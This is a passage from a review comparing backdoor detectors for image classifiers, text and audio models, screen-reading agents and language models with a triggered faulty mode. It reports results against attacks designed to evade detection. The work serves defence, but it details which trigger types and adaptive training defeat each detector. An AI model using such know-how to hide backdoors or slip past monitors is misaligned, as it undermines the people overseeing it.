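Three research teams found that STRIP fails against WaNet. Xian and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.54, and Fu and colleagues got similarly poor results. Li and colleagues found that STRIP caught 2% of warped images at a 15% false alarm rate, whereas flagging images at random would have caught 15%.

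The results for Mahalanobis distance conflict. SCM scored 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on traffic signs, but the standard version did little better than chance in the test of all four detectors. Much of the gap may be because Xian and colleagues had more clean images and used shrinkage. The models also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

Li and colleagues provide separate evidence that warping detectably changes the network's activations. They found that a successful trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction for different images. Their method first uses a scanner to find the target class and estimate the trigger. It then adjusts a copy of the model so that images with the estimated trigger produce activations like those of clean images. If the original model assigns an input to the target class but the adjusted copy does not, the method flags the input. It caught 99.6% of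 warped images but also flagged 14% of clean images from the target class.

Any of the four detectors could also check only inputs that the model assigns to a known target class. If ten classes are equally common, false alarms on 15% of the clean inputs assigned to one class amount to about 1.5% of all clean inputs. This works only if the scanner finds the right class, and it does not help if every class is a target.

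### Triggers that differ from image to image

A sample-specific trigger may work only on the image it was made for, so it may stop working when STRIP blends that image with another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, list STRIP as effective against fixed triggers but not against sample-specific ones. They argue that methods that alter the input do worse when the link between the trigger and the target class is weaker.

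Their rule is too broad, because knowing that a trigger varies between inputs isn't enough to predict how well STRIP will perform. Xian and colleagues tested STRIP against two sample-specific attacks and measured AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.99 against Dynamic, but 0.68 and 0.80 against SSBA. Fu and colleagues obtained similarly mixed results with an invisible sample-specific trigger.

Mahalanobis distance can detect a trigger whether or not its pattern varies, as long as the trigger moves the features somewhere unusual. SCM scored at least 0.97 against both attacks on both data sets.

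SSBA on traffic signs also shows why the covariance matrix matters. SCM scored 0.99, while Euclidean distance scored only 0.22, so poisoned images usually looked more normal than clean ones by that measure. The poisoned features probably differed from clean ones mainly in directions where clean features hardly vary.

### Triggers that depend on the original class

When STRIP blends a TaCT image with one from another class, the model may no longer recognise the source class that the trigger needs. STRIP scored 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on traffic signs. These scores agree with Zhang and colleagues, who list source-specific attacks as a weakness of STRIP.

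TaCT is also difficult for feature-based detectors. The model has to recognise both the trigger and the source class, so poisoned inputs may keep many features of ordinary images from that class. SCM scored 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on traffic signs, its lowest result in the table. Less shrinkage helped on CIFAR-10 too, where the AUROC was 0.97 with β = 0.3 and 0.90 with β = 0.7.

SCM's single mean may be part of the problem. Xian and colleagues did not test a version with one mean per class. Zhang and colleagues list SCAn, Beatrix and TED as effective against source-specific attacks, and SCAn and Beatrix compare an input's features with those of a particular class.

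All-label attacks work on every class but give each one its own target, so the model's output still depends on the original class. Li and colleagues tested STRIP with the same six types of trigger under both rules for assigning targets, which separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of the target. The table shows the share of poisoned images STRIP caught at a 15% false alarm rate.

| Trigger | One target class | A different target for each class |
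|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 96.4% | 51.5% |
| Single altered pixel | 85.2% | 31.2% |
| Faint chessboard | 68.0% | 20.9% |
| Invisible, limited number of changed pixels | 99.95% | 10.5% |
| Invisible, limited overall change | 99.2% | 52.7% |
| WaNet | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| **Average** | **75.1%** | **28.5%** |

The most striking result is in the fourth row. STRIP caught almost every image carrying the trigger when there was one target class, but only about one in ten with all-label targets. The trigger must usually survive blending for STRIP to catch the single-target images, so the drop supports the explanation that blending obscures the original class, which determines the target in an all-label attack.

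Failed triggers explain little of the drop, since the all-label attacks worked on 82% to 90% of images. The method by Li and colleagues caught at least 92% of poisoned images with every trigger. Xian and colleagues did not test SCM against all-label attacks.

### Attacks designed to look normal

Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch make poisoned features similar to clean ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks can easily defeat detectors based on clusters or distances. SCM nevertheless scored between 0.96 and 0.99 in three of its four tests against these attacks, and 0.87 in the other. Even when poisoned and clean features are too similar to form two distinct clusters, a small shift in a direction where clean features hardly vary may still be detectable.

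On CIFAR-10, Xian and colleagues report the same AUROCs for SCM against Blended and Adaptive Blend, to three decimal places, at all four values of β in their appendix. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical scores. The researchers may have plotted one set of results twice, so SCM's 0.96 for Adaptive Blend on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence.

Besides the attack on Mahalanobis distance described earlier, Xian and colleagues tested one that reduces a different measure of the distance between clean and poisoned features. SCM's AUROC against this attack was 0.86 on traffic signs.

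Adaptive attacks also hurt STRIP, even though it does not use features. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.76. SCALE-UP, which multiplies pixel values instead of blending images, had a similar weakness on traffic signs. It scored 0.86 against BadNets, but only 0.55 against Adaptive Patch and 0.51 against Adaptive Blend. These attacks seem to weaken the model's response to an altered trigger as well as making the features look more normal.

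An attacker may also adjust each incoming image to deceive the detector. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested this with unfamiliar images instead of poisoned ones. On unaltered images, a CIFAR-10 model separated normal from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.88 using maximum softmax probability and 0.89 using Mahalanobis distance. Changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the full brightness range reduced these values to 0 and 0.04, which means both methods almost always rated unfamiliar images as more normal than normal ones.

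That test exaggerates the threat to a backdoor detector because it also altered the normal images, while someone attacking a deployed model usually controls only their own inputs. Those inputs would also have to keep a working trigger while evading the detector. Still, an attacker who trained the model knows exactly how it computes its probabilities and features, so a defender should not assume that either score is hard to manipulate.

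### Few poisoned training samples

Poisoning less of the training data can make a backdoor harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, Xian and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data from 5% to 0.3%. SCM's AUROC stayed at 0.99 for BadNets and 0.96 for Blended, but fell from 0.94 to 0.88 for WaNet and from 0.97 to 0.92 for SSBA. By the bell-curve estimate, the detection rate for WaNet fell from about 71% to 51% at a 5% false alarm rate, though Xian and colleagues describe the differences in AUROC as minimal.

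STRIP did much worse on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. *IU* (2026) reports AUROCs for STRIP of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.42 against a barely visible trigger, with 0.16%, 0.39% and 0.62% of the training data poisoned. All three are below chance, and the result was worst at the lowest poisoning rate. This may be because a model trained on fewer poisoned samples responds less confidently to the trigger, so an overlay can override it more easily. In tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, confidence on poisoned samples also rose with the amount of poisoning.

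### Attack types and detectors compared

The last table combines these results with those from the two tests by Fu and colleagues. "Caught" means an AUROC of at least 0.9 in every usable test, which by the bell-curve estimate means catching more than half of poisoned inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. "Missed" means an AUROC below 0.8 in every usable test, or a detection rate of less than about a third. "Mixed" covers everything else. A question mark means the evidence comes from a test with doubtful figures. "Untested" includes cases where the only published results are unusable, as most of those for GEM are.

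The "caught" rating for STRIP on patches leaves out the large test by Kiourti and colleagues, where STRIP did much worse. That test combined patches with other fixed triggers.

| Attack type | Maximum softmax probability | STRIP | Standard Mahalanobis distance | SCM | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or other simple fixed pattern | Missed? | Caught | Mixed | Caught | Untested |
| Blended image | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Caught | Untested |
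| Pattern matched to the network (TrojanNN) | Untested | Missed | Untested | Caught | Untested |
| Stripes with correct training labels (SIG) | Untested | Missed | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Warping (WaNet) | Untested | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed? |
| Sample-specific (Dynamic) | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Caught | Untested |
| Sample-specific and invisible (SSBA and similar) | Caught? | Mixed | Missed? | Caught | Untested |
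| Source-specific (TaCT) | Untested | Missed | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| All-label | Untested | Missed | Caught | Untested | Untested |
| Latent-space adaptive | Untested | Missed | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Combination of two shapes | Missed? | Mixed | Caught | Untested | Untested |
| Photo filter | Untested | Missed | Untested | Untested | Untested |

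## Using the detectors on text, audio and software agents

Mahalanobis distance needs little change outside images, because a neural network also turns sentences and recordings into feature vectors. GEM works on the same vectors. If the model has no classes, GEM has only one cluster and ranks inputs exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. STRIP needs a new way to disturb the input, because two sentences can't be averaged pixel by pixel. It replaces words in text, mixes other recordings into audio, and blends screenshots for an agent that reads a screen.

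### Replacing words instead of blending pixels

The text version of STRIP replaces some words at random in each copy of the input. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, point out that a one-word trigger is as likely to be replaced as any other word. If STRIP replaces half of the words, the trigger remains in about half of the copies. A clean film review can still be clearly positive with half its words replaced, so the model may be about as confident on copies of a clean input as on copies of a poisoned one.

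Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model they trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 and IMDB data sets) and to find offensive tweets. The six attacks used rare words or a fixed sentence as triggers. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, STRIP missed an average of 77% of poisoned inputs on SST-2, 27% on IMDB and 37% on tweets.

Results varied widely around these averages. STRIP missed 92% of inputs with the sentence trigger on SST-2 but fewer than 0.1% on the tweets. It missed every input from the LWP attack on all three data sets. Part of the reason may be that LWP uses two trigger words, because random replacement is more likely to remove at least one of two words than to remove a single word. But there must be another cause, since STRIP missed at most 20% of inputs from RIPPLES, which also uses two.

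### DAN: the largest distance in any layer

Chen and colleagues proposed DAN (Distance-based Anomaly score), which measures Mahalanobis distance in every layer of the model instead of only the last:

1. After each layer, take the vector for the special token that BERT uses to classify a text.
2. Use 80% of the clean validation set to compute the class means and a shared covariance matrix for each layer.
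3. Score the other 20% to find the usual distance μ_i in layer i and its standard deviation σ_i.
4. For an incoming text, compute the squared distance M_i(x) to the nearest class mean in each layer.
5. Rescale the distances and keep the largest.

The score is

S(x) = max_i (M_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

Suppose distances for clean inputs average 800 in layer 6, with a standard deviation of 40, and 1,500 in layer 12, with a standard deviation of 200. An input with distances of 960 and 1,600 is 4 standard deviations above average in layer 6 but only 0.5 in layer 12. DAN takes the larger value, 4, as the input's score. Without rescaling, it would take the 1,600 from layer 12 and miss the anomaly in layer 6.

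Using every layer helps because the layer that best separates poisoned from clean inputs depends on the attack. On SST-2, the AUROC for RIPPLES was 0.52 in the last layer and 0.99 in layer 6. For LWP, it was 1.0 in the first layer and 0.86 in the last. For rare-word triggers, it was 0.54 in the first layer and 1.0 from the seventh to the eleventh. In a comparison on four attacks, the last layer alone missed 70% of poisoned inputs, while DAN, which takes the largest rescaled distance across layers, missed 0.8%. Averaging the distances instead raised the share missed to 8.3%.

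The table gives the average share of poisoned inputs missed across the six attacks. ONION deletes one word at a time and checks whether this lowers the text's perplexity under a second language model. RAP adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence and flags inputs where confidence barely falls.

| Data set | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.4% | 39.5% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
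| IMDB | 27.2% | 25.1% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Tweets | 36.5% | 67.7% | 18.6% | 9.5% |

DAN's false alarm rate was 5.2% to 6.2%, slightly above the 5% target. These rates cover only texts that the model assigned to the target class. Chen and colleagues assume the defender can guess this class, since an attacker is likely to aim for the label that matters most, such as "not spam" in a spam filter.

DAN did worst on BERT against EP, an attack that changes only the model's internal representation of the trigger word. DAN missed 30% of those inputs among the tweets. With DeBERTa, a newer model, it missed 45% of inputs with the sentence trigger.

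Many users download a model and then train it further on their own clean data. When Chen and colleagues did this, the backdoors survived and became harder for RAP and STRIP to detect. In a model backdoored using Yelp reviews and then trained further on SST-2, RAP and STRIP each missed more than three-quarters of poisoned inputs, while DAN missed none. DAN also needs only one run of the model per input, compared with 20 for STRIP in these tests.

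They also tried attacks that penalise the model during training if poisoned features lie far from clean ones. DAN missed 10% of inputs with a sentence trigger and at most 1.5% with either of the two other triggers. The penalty reduced the distances overall, but the poisoned texts still stood out in some layers. Training can still shape a model's features to hide an anomaly, so a detector that works against one such attack may fail against a better one.

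### DUP: changes from one layer to the next

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how features change between layers. The distance part resembles SCM, with one overall mean and a shrunk covariance matrix. It uses only the three layers where clean inputs of different classes form the most distinct clusters. After detection, DUP uses the flagged inputs to remove the backdoor from the model.

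For the second part, the detector subtracts each layer's features from the next layer's. It then uses a singular value decomposition to break these changes into separate directions and measure the size s_j of each. The score is the share taken by the largest:

r(x) = s_1 / Σ_j s_j

The score is 0.4 if the sizes are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.7 if they are 7, 1, 1 and 1. The higher score is more suspicious because a single direction dominates the changes. The detector puts both parts on a common scale and takes a weighted average.

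Hu and colleagues tested BERT, BART and the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular writing style and a particular sentence structure. The table averages the results over the models, attacks and three data sets (SST-2, Yelp reviews and news articles). NAS, another feature-based method, counts neurons whose activity falls outside its normal range.

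| Detector | AUROC | Poisoned inputs missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.529 | 85.3% | 11.9% |
| DAN | 0.841 | 48.4% | 17.6% |
| NAS | 0.946 | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DUP | 0.981 | 6.3% | 5.9% |

STRIP was barely better than chance on SST-2, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55 for every combination of model and attack. Replacing words was therefore almost no help in distinguishing backdoored inputs from clean ones.

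The between-layer score, the main new part of DUP, contributed much less than the headline result suggests. Hu and colleagues removed it in 12 tests on SST-2. For BART with a rare-word trigger, AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.857. In the other 11 tests, the score changed AUROC by no more than about 0.01, and the average change was close to zero. Most of DUP's success therefore comes from Mahalanobis distance.

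### Why DAN's results disagree

DAN did far worse in Hu and colleagues' test than in the original test by Chen and colleagues. On SST-2 with BERT and a sentence trigger, it missed 96% of poisoned inputs in Hu's test and 0.3% in Chen's. With a rare word as the trigger, it missed 41% in Hu's test and 0% in Chen's.

DAN's AUROC of 0.580 on the sentence trigger looks odd beside another result from Hu and colleagues. Their own detector, DUP, had an AUROC of 0.998 on the same trigger when they ran it on all of BERT's layers, as DAN does. The between-layer score cannot explain the gap, because DUP did just as well on this attack without it. The remaining possible causes are the shrunk covariance, the single mean, the way of combining layers, or a fault in the DAN run.

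The lack of shrinkage is a plausible cause, because BERT has 768 features per layer and DAN may have had too few clean texts to estimate their covariance. DAN's false alarm rate on the news articles was 41%, against a target of 5%, which also suggests a fitting problem. A defender using DAN would be wise to add shrinkage and check the false alarm rate on fresh clean texts.

DUP's choice of layers carries a risk that its tests did not cover. In BERT, the late layers usually separate the classes best, but RIPPLES was easiest to detect in the middle layers. Each of the last three layers detected it with an AUROC of 0.85 or less. DAN avoids having to guess which layer will reveal an attack by taking the largest rescaled distance over all layers.

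### When plain distance beats Mahalanobis distance

Xian and colleagues also tested SCM on SST-2 with BERT, against the SOS and LWS attacks. SCM clearly outperformed STRIP on both, but on SOS it did worse than two simpler feature-based methods, which use Euclidean distance and mean absolute deviation. They conclude that text attacks leave a good deal of information in the features.

This is the reverse of the image tests, where scaling by the covariance helped SCM against almost every attack. The cause may be that SCM uses a single mean, so it counts the difference between negative and positive texts as ordinary variation, and a trigger probably shifts the features in that same direction.

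### Mixing in other recordings

STRIP is easier to adapt to sound than to text, because two recordings can be added together much as two images can. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed each input with ten clean recordings. Their main model identified which of 251 people was speaking. The table gives the AUROC of STRIP and of STEP, the detector they propose.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
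|---|---|---|
| Everyday sound clip (Natural) | 1.0000 | 0.9985 |
| Steady tone (SineTone) | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| Tone too high to hear (Ultrasonic) | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |
| Altered pitch and spectrum (PBSM) | 0.9161 | 0.9734 |
| Musical effect over the whole clip (JingleBack) | 0.8842 | 0.9496 |
| Change of emotional tone (EmoBack) | 0.7656 | 0.9765 |
| Echo of a particular room (TrojanRoom) | 0.7623 | 0.9567 |
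| **Average** | **0.9039** | **0.9792** |

STRIP can detect an audio trigger that is a separate sound, such as a tone or a sound clip, because the trigger is still there after mixing and the model keeps naming the target speaker. It is less reliable when the trigger is a property of the original speech, such as an echo or a tone of voice, which becomes much less distinct when mixed with a voice that lacks it. For the room echo, a threshold that made the two error rates equal would miss 30% of poisoned recordings and flag 30% of clean ones. WaNet's image warp defeats STRIP in a similar way.

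STEP adds a second test, for labels that change too easily rather than too rarely. Besides mixing in other voices, it makes 11 mild changes to the recording, such as adding noise, altering the speed slightly or simulating another room. A clean recording should keep its label under these changes, but a delicate trigger may stop working, and the label will then flip back. STEP records how often the label changes in each test and compares the pattern with that of clean recordings. It needs 26 extra queries per input but uses only the predicted label, so it works on services that hide their probabilities, where STRIP cannot run.

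In further tests, STEP's average AUROC was 0.98 with a different speaker-recognition network. It fell to between 0.91 and 0.93 when both the network and the task changed, from recognising speakers to recognising spoken commands.

Other image detectors did badly on sound. One of them, SCALE-UP, multiplies pixel values, which for audio means changing the volume. Many audio models adjust every clip to a standard volume before processing it, which cancels the change, and SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.50. On a speaker-verification system without this step, it was above 0.98. Anyone adapting a detector to a new kind of data should check that the model's preprocessing does not undo the detector's changes to the input.

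### Software agents that read a screen

An agent that operates a phone or computer takes an instruction and a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. *IDEA* tests detectors on five backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text:

- Patch: an icon in a fixed position makes the agent click a fixed point.
- Popup: a banner makes the agent click on it.
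- TypeText: an icon makes the agent type a chosen text.
- Grounding: an icon appears anywhere on the screen and the agent clicks on it, so the target moves.
- Adaptive-Blend: a faint pattern covers the screen, and the agent still responds to changes in the instruction.

STRIP blended each screenshot with ten clean ones in equal parts. The Mahalanobis detector used the last-layer features at the point where the model begins to write its action. IDEA is also the name of the detector the researchers propose. The table gives detection rates with thresholds set for 1% false alarms instead of the usual 5%.

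| Attack | STRIP | Mahalanobis distance | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Popup | 3.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| TypeText | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Grounding | 16.9% | 53.2% | 96.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5.8% | 89.1% | 89.8% |

The STRIP column comes from a separate test and is not strictly comparable with the other two. It includes every step with a trigger, while the others include only steps on which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This difference can't explain the largest gaps, because the agent obeyed the Popup trigger on all 1,000 steps.

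STRIP may have performed poorly partly because of how its entropy was calculated. An agent has no fixed set of classes, so the researchers computed entropy over nine types of action, such as clicking or typing. This measures uncertainty about which type of action to take, but not about where to click, so a backdoor that only moves the click could leave the entropy almost unchanged. However, the Patch backdoor also moves a click, and STRIP detected nearly all of those steps.

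Scores based on the agent's confidence did even worse. The researchers tried the entropy of its candidate actions and the gap between the top two probabilities, both of which are similar to maximum softmax probability. Neither detected more than 2% of poisoned steps for any attack. On four of the five attacks, their AUROCs were between 0.35 and 0.39, so the agent was usually more confident on poisoned steps than on clean ones, as backdoored image classifiers tend to be.

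Mahalanobis distance was weaker only on Grounding, where the features of poisoned steps stayed close to those of clean steps. Even there its AUROC was 0.989, and at a 5% false alarm rate it caught at least 98% of poisoned steps for all five attacks. The strict threshold caused most of the misses. Shrinking the covariance matrix made almost no difference, even though the researchers fitted it on fewer clean steps than the model's 2,048 features. With so few steps, every step used in the fit had exactly the same distance, so they had to set the threshold on other clean steps.

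A strict threshold is hard to avoid with agents because they take many steps. If false alarms were independent, a 20-step task would have a 64% chance of at least one at a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, and an 18% chance at 1% per step.

In a control test, the researchers displayed three of the triggers to an agent with no backdoor. The Mahalanobis detector raised alarms on 1.0% to 1.1% of steps, no more often than on ordinary screens. The icon or pattern alone was therefore not unusual enough to cause an alarm, and in backdoored agents the detector was reacting to the trigger's effect on the model.

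### Checking what controls the agent

IDEA first runs the Mahalanobis detector with a loose threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed. It then tests every step above the threshold in two ways. It gives the agent up to four different instructions, each naming another item on the screen, and measures how far the features move. It also blurs up to four regions of the screenshot, one at a time, and again measures how far the features move. On a normal step, the instruction should strongly influence the features. If the instruction has too little influence or one region has too much, compared with clean steps at a similar Mahalanobis distance, IDEA raises an alarm and identifies the region.

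This raised detection for Grounding from 53% to 96%, because a triggered agent largely ignored the new instructions. It barely improved detection of the other four attacks. The researchers chose the final formula after seeing results for all five attacks, so they also tested it on two new backdoored models. With Grounding on a different, larger model, IDEA detected 88% of poisoned steps and Mahalanobis distance detected 30%. With a new full-screen pattern, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, detecting 99.8% compared with 97.5% for IDEA.

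The two-stage design adds little time on average. An ordinary step took 0.65 seconds, and the Mahalanobis check added 0.03. The full examination added about 0.8 seconds, but fewer than one in 30 of the timed clean steps needed it. IDEA needed about 400 clean steps for calibration. With 200, its detection rate for Adaptive-Blend fell to 72%, below the 85% for Mahalanobis distance alone.

### Language models with a hidden second mode

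Some backdoors produce outputs that vary with the input. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions properly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The second set of names acts as a trigger, but the triggered answer still depends on the question and is sometimes right.

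They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both sets. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The next table shows how much results depended on the task. "Mean" is the average AUROC over many detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, and "best" is the highest AUROC any of them reached.

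| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | Not learned | Not learned |

The "best" columns overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, since a defender could not know in advance which detector to choose. "Not learned" means that Llama did not learn the faulty behaviour, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn to behave differently on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did poorly on both.

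The science and population results also call for caution because the answers were accidentally imbalanced. Almost all the easy science questions had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false", and the population questions were similarly skewed. The clean test inputs therefore differed sharply from the ones used for fitting, which can make any detector based on distance from normal features unreliable.

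A high AUROC did not always mean that a detector had identified the faulty reasoning. On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its behaviour with the second set of names, yet some detectors separated the two sets almost perfectly, possibly by responding to the names themselves. Results on most tasks were also better in an earlier version of the data with just one name for each mode, which supports this explanation. In a real attack, detecting the trigger is as useful as detecting its effect, but a detector that responds to names may also flag harmless unfamiliar ones.

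Combining several feature-based detectors is unlikely to help much on tasks where they detect poorly. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method, so the two tended to fail in the same cases. Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network influences the answer, were less closely related to the feature-based ones, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where feature-based detectors did not, but simply joining the two kinds of measurement did not improve detection.
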